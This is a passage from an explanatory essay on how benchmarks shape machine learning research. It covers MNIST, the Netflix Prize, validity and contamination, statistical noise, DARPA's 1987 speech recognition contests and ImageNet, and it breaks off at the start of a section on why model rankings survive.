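# How benchmarks shape machine learning research, and whether a field needs one or several

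## What a benchmark is and what it does for a research field

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric that a research community uses to compare methods. The word comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut in a surface to mark a fixed height for measurements. Computer scientists tried shared tests as early as the late 1950s, but the practice became common only in the late 1980s. David Aha, then a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets on a public server, and researchers began to run their programs on the same examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, dates the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm" to those years. In a 2024 talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt called benchmarks the keystone of the machine learning community.

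Fields differ in how many benchmarks they have. Image recognition researchers relied on one, ImageNet, for most of the 2010s. Developers of language models report results on dozens. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, has none that its researchers agree on.

### The parts, and one submission

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks a benchmark into four components: the problem to solve, a dataset in two parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The problem is to identify the digit in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The training set holds 60,000 images labeled with the right answers, which researchers may use however they like. The test set holds another 10,000, which are used only for scoring. The metric, the rule that turns a system's outputs into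 a score, is the share of test images that the system gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept the leaderboard on a personal web page. In February 1999 it ranged from 12.0% error for a plain linear classifier down to 0.7% for a version of LeNet-4, a neural network.

The Netflix Prize, for example, was a contest in predicting film ratings that Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009 for a million dollars. Each team downloaded about 100 million ratings that nearly 500,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films. It fitted a model to them by whatever means it liked, then used the model to predict about three million ratings that Netflix had kept secret. Netflix scored the predictions on half of the secret ratings and posted the team's place on a leaderboard, and the team could then make changes and try again. Netflix used the other half, on which no team had received feedback, to choose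 the winner. In *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan count 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams.

Today's language models mostly reach the public without an independent comparison. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparison has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where the developer chooses which benchmarks to highlight.

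### What a field gets out of it

Before researchers can optimise a model for "reasoning", they have to choose a task that stands for it and a way of marking the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. People who disagree about what reasoning is can still agree on which of two models solved more of the problems.

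A widely watched benchmark score also concentrates researchers' effort on one problem. Matrix factorisation, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from the two lists, had been available for film recommendation since 1998. Its advantage over older methods became clear only when contestants used it to climb the Netflix leaderboard. Benchmark designers therefore have considerable power over a field's agenda, partly through what they leave out. The digits used to make MNIST came from two groups, originally Census Bureau employees for training and high-school students for testing. MNIST's creators mixed the groups so that researchers could study learning without also having to cope with a change of handwriting between training and testing. Ignoring that change was reasonable in the 1990s, and benchmark designers returned to it decades later.

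Fixed data lets separate groups build on each other's results, and it is hard to do without. Barocas and colleagues imagine the alternative, normal in many sciences, in which each researcher publishes a sampling procedure and others use it to collect their own data. When researchers carefully remade the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, every model's score dropped. Differences of that size between laboratories' datasets would obscure most of the improvements researchers wanted to compare.

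Leaderboards are also useful to funders and newcomers. The American defence research agency DARPA turned to shared speech-recognition tests in the late 1980s largely because it had no other way of telling whether the work it funded was making progress. Newcomers can earn a good score without credentials. For example, a pseudonymous contestant, Simon Funk, often gets the credit for matrix factorisation's success in the Netflix contest. Even critics accept most of these benefits. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, call benchmarking "an unusually effective epistemic choice" before setting out its drawbacks.

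### How a score can mislead

A benchmark score is an average over the particular questions on the test, but people want to know the average over all questions of that kind, most of which are not on the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the first average to estimate the second: the model does not depend on the test data, the test examples are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that population. Extending it to other datasets, and from those to "image classification" in general, takes further assumptions.

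Biased data can make a benchmark score misleading. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that two benchmarks for facial analysis consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned faces, so a system could score well on them and still fail on darker-skinned faces. Bias can also raise scores for the groups that models more often serve worst. Adult, a popular dataset from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Almost everyone labeled "Black" or "female" in it earned less, so predicting "no" for them is nearly always correct. A standard logistic regression is about 85% accurate overall, 91% on Black people and nearly 93% on women, which could be misread as evidence that the model works best for these groups.

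Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critiques, describes a model that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was recognising chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which were visible in most of the positive images. The score was correct, but it measured how well the model spotted patients who were already being treated. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the images with chest drains were excluded.

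External validity is the degree to which a result holds on other data or in real use. A test can lack it even when it measures the right thing. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on its problems does not predict success with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

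Competition can also make a benchmark's score less informative. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later broadened this into what people now call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, arguing that a score is informative only while it moves together with the underlying ability, and that optimising for the score weakens this relationship. This can happen without cheating if researchers keep the changes that raise the score and drop the ones that don't, including changes that would have helped outside the test.

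Contamination, a cruder problem, occurs when the training data includes test questions or answers. This is hard to prevent when the training data is a large part of the internet and the test is also online. In 2023 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Both groups had the same difficulty rating, so the obvious explanation is that the model had memorized the earlier problems. Developers have disclosed little about contamination. Eriksson and colleagues cite a count from October 2024 in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

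### When a lead is only noise

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. A different 1,000 questions from the same source would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

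Suppose a second model scores 81%. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, their scores would vary independently, and the one-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the lead may well be luck.

When both models answer the same questions, the analyst can compare them one question at a time. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there are 20 of these and the rival wins 15, the standard error of the difference shrinks to about 0.45 points, less than half of a one-point lead. If there are 314 and the rival wins 162, the overall scores are still 81% and 80%, but the standard error is back at 1.8 points and the lead could easily be chance. Pairing helps more when the models tend to miss the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

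Scores are less certain when a test is small or its questions are related. HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, has 164 problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error for a model with 50% accuracy on it at 4 percentage points. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share one passage, so a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found on real data that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Only 16% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

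Noise also matters a lot in judging whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, close to the level of human experts, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the noise in that gap. It rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated or worse.

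That count depends heavily on how the researchers treated test size. They used the square root of each test's size to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating, so 1,000 questions count as about 32, and the standard error in the example above grows from 1.3 points to 7. With the full sizes, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation category, although their order hardly changed. Saturation can also be good news, because if the test was valid, it means that the models have learned the task, as with MNIST, where accuracy is now about 99.87%.

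### Hardt's puzzle

Statisticians have long held that a test set should be locked away and used only once, at the end. An extreme case shows why. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about half will score above 50% by luck. The majority answers from those sets will score around 70% on the test but still 50% on new questions, because the leaderboard's scores leaked information about the test answers. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls machine learning competitions a perfect example of this danger, which statisticians blame for many false findings in other sciences.

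Machine learning researchers broke the rule by putting test sets on the internet and running tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular ones, each informed by the last. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt wrote in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to the textbook account, benchmarks used this way should have failed, but the field advanced by using them.

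Part of the answer is that the ranking of models holds even where their scores do not, as later checks on ImageNet confirmed, and a reader choosing a method needs only the ranking. It is less clear why reusing the test set did so little damage. One possible explanation is that researchers report a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so most of the feedback from the test set is never published. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm, the Ladder, which releases a new score only when it improves on the best so far by some margin. They proved that a leaderboard run this way accurately measures the performance of its leading model. In practice, researchers also see the scores of their failed attempts, so the proof is only a partial explanation.

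Hardt does not expect the lucky stability of model rankings to last. It dates from a time when everyone trained on the same data. Now each developer trains on a different slice of the web, and a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

### One benchmark or several

A field with only one benchmark would have the most concentrated effort and the plainest comparisons, but it would also take on all of that benchmark's defects. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "benchmark lottery" for their finding that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test than on the method. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites this result as evidence against benchmark-centred culture as a whole. An unlucky choice of benchmark can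 turn researchers away from a better method. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival technique, did as well as neural networks on tests such as digit recognition, which was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Later benchmarks showed neural networks to be far superior.

Using several benchmarks spreads that risk, but it also lets researchers advertise the tests they win, and anyone who wants an overall winner must decide how much each test counts. Lotfi and colleagues still favour plural evaluation, for a reason that applies directly to interpretability. Anyone can check whether a model has named the digit correctly, but researchers have yet to settle the criteria for a good explanation of the model's inner workings. A single benchmark would commit the field to one answer before anyone knows whether it is right. Several benchmarks could keep the question open, but a research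 group might then work for years without learning that its method is worse than another group's.

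## Speech recognition from 1987: a benchmark imposed by a funder

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" and accused researchers of winning money through deceit and glamour. He argued that people hear only part of what others say and guess the rest, which is why a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A machine that typed whatever it heard would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also called the researchers' work "an experience, not an experiment", because they learned nothing definite from the elaborate systems they built.

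The letter did a lot of damage. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it, according to Furui (2015) in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, blame Pierce for a lack of American funding from 1970 to 1986, interrupted only by one programme in the early 1970s. By the end of that period, AI as a whole had a bad reputation because companies had oversold "expert systems", programs that reasoned from hand-written rules.

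### The terms of the contest

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete for it. Each team would build a system to transcribe recordings that the team had never heard. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea and Wayne with organising the contest, while *Datasets* credits Wayne with the idea. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, lists Commander Sears as the programme's manager.

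The contestants worked on the narrow task of recognizing spoken questions and commands for a naval database. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, wrote about 2,800 sentences with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory with no system in the contest, picked the test sentences and sent them out shortly before each meeting.

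BBN's own results show why a laboratory's private tests were not enough. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, says that in early 1987 its system was 98.2% accurate on two speakers from BBN and 89.9% accurate on four recorded at Texas Instruments. BBN attributed the difference at least partly to its own speakers reading more carefully.

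The rules for the first round prohibited laboratories from tuning their systems by repeatedly running them on the test sentences, but made exceptions for comparing grammars, algorithms and much else. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, who wrote the rules, conceded in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that so much reuse "constitutes training on test material" and limits what the sentences could be used for later. To address this, DARPA supplied new sentences for each round.

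### Scoring one sentence

The contest's main metric, word error rate, compares the system's output with a reference transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the speaker says "show me the three ships now in San Diego" and the system prints "show me three ships not in the San Diego". The contest's dictionary treated "San Diego" as one word, so the spoken sentence has eight words. The system dropped the first "the" (a deletion), turned "now" into "not" (a substitution) and put an extra "the" before "San Diego" (an insertion). Its word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. It got six of the eight words right, or 75%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the second ignores insertions. A system that inserts enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

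Scoring software must align a system's output with the reference transcript before it can count errors, and it picks the alignment with the smallest total penalty. Scoring was hard to standardise because systems wrote words in different forms. Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that BBN's system printed "San" and "Diego" as separate words, while Carnegie Mellon's printed "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". Without a common spelling, a system could lose points for words it had recognised.

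The alignment also made bad systems look better than they were, because in a long string of wrong words some will match the reference by luck. A researcher named Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser with a true insertion rate of 100% and a true deletion rate of 26.9%. The standard procedure measured these rates as 73.2% and 0.16%. For a recogniser as good as the best in the contest, the procedure was accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

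### BBN against Carnegie Mellon

BBN's entry, BYBLOS, was a hidden Markov model. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the technique to cryptography research that the government sponsored in the 1960s. The model treats speech as a chain of short states, roughly pieces of phonemes, which nobody can observe directly. Each state has one set of probabilities for the sounds it produces and another for the state that comes next. BBN estimated these from recordings and their transcripts, and nobody had to mark by hand where each phoneme began. To recognise a sentence, the program searched for the word sequence W that gave the highest value of

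P(X | W) × P(W)

where X is the recorded sound, cut into hundredths of a second. The first term is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which comes from a grammar. In BBN's early versions the grammar simply allowed a sequence or ruled it out.

Carnegie Mellon's system, ANGEL, used much more phonetic knowledge. It labelled stretches of sound as phonemes and matched the labels against a pronunciation dictionary, which the researchers had expanded with more than 150 hand-written rules. One rule allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to become a "y". The matching program also penalised phonemes that were too long or too short, such as a "b" that lasted more than 30 milliseconds.

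According to Koch and Peterson, the hidden Markov model narrowly beat the rule-based system in 1987, which surprised everyone involved and might have been a fluke. In 1988 DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

Pallett's records suggest that the first round was a poor comparison between systems. In March 1987 BBN's system transcribed 100 sentences by four people, after training on recordings of those same people. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences by ten people whose voices its system had not trained on. This was much harder. Schwartz and colleagues put the error rate for unfamiliar speakers at two to three times the rate for familiar ones. The laboratories could also choose their own grammars and scoring software. Even without these differences, a lead of less than about three percentage points could easily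 be luck, because each test had only about 830 words and error rates were around 10%. The true margin of error was wider still because the words came from so few speakers.

The tests became fairer with each round. The two kinds of system shared 100 test sentences in October 1987 and all 300 in June 1988. But the rule-based side had started to change its method before that first full comparison. By April 1988, Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for Sphinx, a new system that was itself a hidden Markov model.

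BBN's word error rate kept falling, from 7.5% in October 1987 to 3.4% the following spring, on new sentences but with the same grammar, which allowed only certain words to follow each word. Much of the gain came from faster computers, which let BBN add measurements of how the sound was changing from moment to moment and run many more experiments. Some of those experiments used the October test, which had by then become practice material.

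The same results partly vindicate Pierce's argument that listeners rely on knowing what a speaker is likely to say. Without a grammar, BBN's error rate in October 1987 was 32%. A crude list of permitted word pairs removed more than three-quarters of the errors.

By 1989, Schwartz and colleagues noted, systems made too few errors on the test for reliable comparisons. In their last experiments, for example, a technique for smoothing the model's probabilities cut the error rate from 3.4% to 2.7% on the 1988 test but raised it from 2.9% to 3.1% on the next one. Because errors were so few, BBN designed a looser grammar that would roughly double the error rate.

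### Why a crude number settled the argument

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a science can judge its work. In organic evaluation, a few peers review a paper, and then the field slowly adopts the idea or ignores it. Researchers weigh many qualities at once, such as novelty, robustness, cost and theoretical interest, and nobody knows how long the field will take to decide. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or two qualities to measure in advance, standardises the test and announces a result.

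AI researchers had relied on organic evaluation, which had not produced agreement. One camp wanted programs to imitate human reasoning, another wanted formal logic, and a third took the brain as its model. Each could point to a virtue that the others lacked. DARPA's managers often didn't have the expertise to judge between them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" in the room when researchers presented their work.

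Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models for speech as "dumb engineering", which was a reasonable judgement about theory, since the models explained very little about language. Word error rate made that objection irrelevant to the funding decision, because even a linguist who thought the models were shallow had to admit that they got more words right. Koch and Peterson conclude that the contests showed decisively that statistical methods were more effective. Given Pallett's account of the mismatched first tests, that is too strong for 1987, though they were right about which methods were better. Carnegie Mellon's own change of method is better evidence for this than any margin between the two laboratories.

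The contest could settle the matter partly because the loser was able to learn from the winner. BBN had been surprised to find that its system worked best with a single pronunciation for each word, because the model already captured how neighbouring sounds alter a phoneme. Other laboratories listed ten or more pronunciations for some words. The argument over whether to describe pronunciation with rules could now be tested with one change to the dictionary. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives from Sphinx, and Schwartz and colleagues say its performance "improved dramatically".

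The benchmark's timing also helped. Hidden Markov models were about twenty years old by then, but earlier computers had been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train large ones. A contest in 1975 might have favoured rule-based systems, and a funder who trusted the result might have dropped the better approach.

Researchers gave up some of their independence in exchange for this clarity. DARPA chose the problem, divided it into tasks and decided what counted as success. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but *Datasets* quotes a recollection that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Koch and Peterson argue that this way of working later helped turn AI into a monoculture, but for some years journals still rewarded other qualities. The first editor of the main machine learning journal asked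 for theoretical and psychological evaluation alongside test scores. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data.

### Donoho's explanation

Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls DARPA's invention a "common task". The Netflix Prize followed the same arrangement. The statistician David Donoho, who called it the "common task framework" in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), built a general theory of progress on it. He described it as the "secret sauce" of machine learning and thought other sciences had underrated it.

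In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), Donoho credits the recent speed of AI research to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of data anyone can download, code anyone can rerun, and a challenge with a public score. When a field has all three, a newcomer can reproduce the best result in an afternoon and start trying to beat it, and improvements spread as fast as people can copy them. A field that lacks one of the three loses most of the benefit, because each group has to rebuild what another group already has.

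The speech contests had the challenge and the shared data, but testing systems and sharing methods were still laborious. In 1987 three officials, including Sears and Pallett, travelled to BBN to read sentences into a microphone and wait up to 40 seconds for each answer. For a demonstration that October, BBN carried the sound between buildings over unused telephone wires. Laboratories shared ideas mainly through meetings and advice. Progress was still rapid, which suggests that a shared test can contribute a lot to progress even before code is easy to exchange.

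It is harder to tell how much of the later acceleration came from Donoho's three ingredients, because computing power and the supply of data grew over the same years, and hidden Markov models needed both. The theory is also little help in judging whether a task was worth improving on, since it concerns how fast people improve.

### What the error rate left out

Word error rate counts every word equally. In the example above, the missing "the" is harmless and "not" for "now" gives the user the wrong ships, but each counts as one error. The contest's organisers knew the measure was crude, but it was good enough to separate systems that differed widely. It is less useful for choosing between two systems that make equally few mistakes of different kinds.

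The test sentences were also unusually predictable. BBN had generated them from about 950 patterns, and the contest's grammars came from the same patterns. Schwartz and colleagues found that people who knew the subject and kept to the vocabulary still tended to produce sentences that the patterns did not cover. On sentences independent of the patterns, the word-pair grammar gave an error rate of 22%, partly because it prohibited some pairs that people used. A statistical grammar, which treated unfamiliar pairs as unlikely instead of impossible, gave 10% on the same sentences.

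In their 1996 paper, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan raised a different worry. Researchers had spent years adjusting the parts of the leading systems to one another, so almost any really new idea would make such a system worse at first. If researchers kept only the changes that lowered the error rate, they would discard that idea before anyone had refined it, and the field would settle at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a very different system would do better. The three proposed that the field tolerate temporary increases in error for the sake of promising ideas, such as features closer to human hearing.

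A year later, *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared machines with people on six collections of speech and found that the machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. We would expect such a gap if the field were stuck at a local optimum, but also if it were improving steadily and still had a long way to go.

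Later history gives the argument some support. Bourlard and Morgan had been combining neural networks with hidden Markov models since around 1990, but most of the field preferred a simpler statistical technique for the next two decades. Then in 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported that a deep neural network had cut the error rate on a test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, and the field switched within a few years. But the delay may have had more to do with hardware than with the benchmark, since large networks were impractical to train until researchers began using graphics processors. The field was also persuaded by a drop in word error rate, the measure that Bourlard and colleagues blamed for suppressing new ideas, so this kind of benchmark seems to spread an idea very effectively once it works, even if it does little to protect the idea before then.

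An error rate averaged over all the words in a test can hide differences between speakers. In BBN's live test in 1987, the error rate was 4.4% for Sears, 5% for Pallett and 12% for the third official. Of the ten speakers in the first test of unfamiliar voices, nine were white and the organisers had not recorded the race of the other. TIMIT, a larger speech collection from the same DARPA programme, had 630 speakers, of whom 91.7% were white and 70% were men. Its creators left people with foreign accents off the published disc.

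In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations, with an error rate of about 6%. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for the white speakers and 35% for the Black speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. The gap was just as large for identical phrases spoken by members of both groups, so differences in wording could not explain it. The researchers attributed the gap to the part of the systems that models sound, which had probably been trained on too little Black speech.

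The companies trained on their own data, so the speech collections of the 1980s did not cause this directly. But like the early contests, the companies habitually judged a system by one average. Word error rate worked well enough here, and Koenecke and colleagues only needed to calculate it separately for each group.

Some failures barely change the word error rate, because it counts every added word equally, however harmful. Koenecke and another group of colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for *Careless Whisper* (2024). In about 1% of transcriptions, it added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech tends to have longer pauses.

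## ImageNet: one dataset that redirected computer vision

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and colleagues released in 2009. Nobody had to use it, whereas DARPA could make speech researchers take its tests because it was funding them. Still, almost everyone in image recognition used ImageNet for most of the following decade. It is probably the best example in favour of relying on a single benchmark. Its popularity also led researchers to look unusually hard for its faults.

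### Building the dataset

Earlier image collections were small. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest in object recognition, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. ImageNet's creators wanted to cover most English nouns, so they took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a tree, with "whippet" several levels below "dog". For each category they collected pictures from Flickr and several search engines. Search engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they also tried longer queries such as "whippet greyhound" and translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

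Many of the results had little to do with the query. To filter them, the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who read a definition of the category and picked out the pictures that fitted it. Several workers voted on each picture. People agree more readily about "cat" than about "Burmese cat", so the team first collected at least ten votes per picture on a sample from each category, then worked out how many votes the other pictures needed. Barocas and colleagues put the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries. An independent group checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest organisers' history, reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

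The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and used only 1,000 of those categories. Since 2012 its data has consisted of about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean this subset. Its categories cover the visual world unevenly. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. The contest then had about 120 breeds of dog and three categories of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

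### Five guesses per picture

Each picture has one official label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong:

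top-5 error = test images whose label is not among the five guesses / all test images

The rule is lenient, but it can still count reasonable answers as wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting on a street. A program answers "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier". All five are plausible, but if the official label is some other breed, the program gets no credit. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label.

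The organisers also tried two other measures. Top-1 error counts only the program's top-ranked label. Hierarchical error gives a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for labelling a dog as a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest for their data.

### The 2012 result

The winning teams in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed procedures to describe small patches of each picture, for example by the directions of the edges in them. They then combined each picture's descriptions into one long list of numbers and trained a fairly simple classifier on these lists. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%.

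In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered as SuperVision. They replaced these stages with one convolutional neural network, the type that LeCun had used to read digits. Such a network slides small filters across the pixels and records where each filter's pattern appears. Further layers of filters process these results and can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, until the last layer predicts the category. The filters start as random numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on the training images, so nobody has to design them. SuperVision's network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable numbers. The team randomly switched off some of its units during training, a technique called dropout, to stop it from memorising the training images.

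SuperVision's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used the older approach, had 26.2%. The gap slightly exaggerates SuperVision's lead, because its best entry had trained on extra ImageNet pictures; with only the contest's own training data, SuperVision's error was 16.4%. On 100,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between the two teams is about 0.2 percentage points, so luck cannot explain a lead of almost ten points. The speech contests of 1987 were far too small to give such a clear result.

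Other researchers switched to deep convolutional networks almost at once. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most entries used these networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used them, and the winner's error on the same test images was 6.7%. In 2015 a Microsoft network reached about 3.6%, lower than the 5.1% error that Andrej Karpathy, then a Stanford student, had scored after practising on the task.

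### Rebuilding the test

By then researchers had spent years reusing the same test pictures, mostly the 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to find out whether researchers had fitted their models to those pictures. They did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. The risk was probably even greater for CIFAR-10, because experiments on it took little compute. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentions more than 15,000 papers that report results on it.

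Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they returned to Flickr, gathered pictures uploaded in about the same period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

A model's score could drop on the new pictures for three reasons. Researchers might have tuned it to the old test set, the new pictures might be of a different kind, or the new sample might be harder by chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point. Separating the other two explanations requires comparing many models. If tuning were the cause, later models should lose the most, because they came after more years of tuning to the old test set.

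Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss in top-5 accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the later models tended to lose slightly less than the earlier ones, and the order hardly changed, as these examples from the ImageNet test show:

| Model | Accuracy on old pictures (top-1) | Accuracy on new pictures (top-1) | Old rank | New rank |
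|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On average, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet pictures came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones, and the equivalent gain for CIFAR-10 was 1.7 points. This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which the later gains don't carry over to new pictures, but overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

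Most of the drop seems to have come from a detail of the filtering. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked each picture as an example of its category. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on a test set in which this share roughly matched the original's, but rose by 2.1 points on one made from the pictures workers picked most often. Both sets contained correctly labeled pictures from Flickr. The choice between them changed scores by about as much as all the progress in convolutional networks since AlexNet.

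Logan Engstrom and colleagues later showed that even the matched set was harder than the original. With only about ten votes per picture, the measured share is noisy, and most pictures on Flickr were poorer examples than those in ImageNet. A new picture that seemed to match was therefore often a poorer example that had received a high share by chance. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of the drop.

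### Why the order survives

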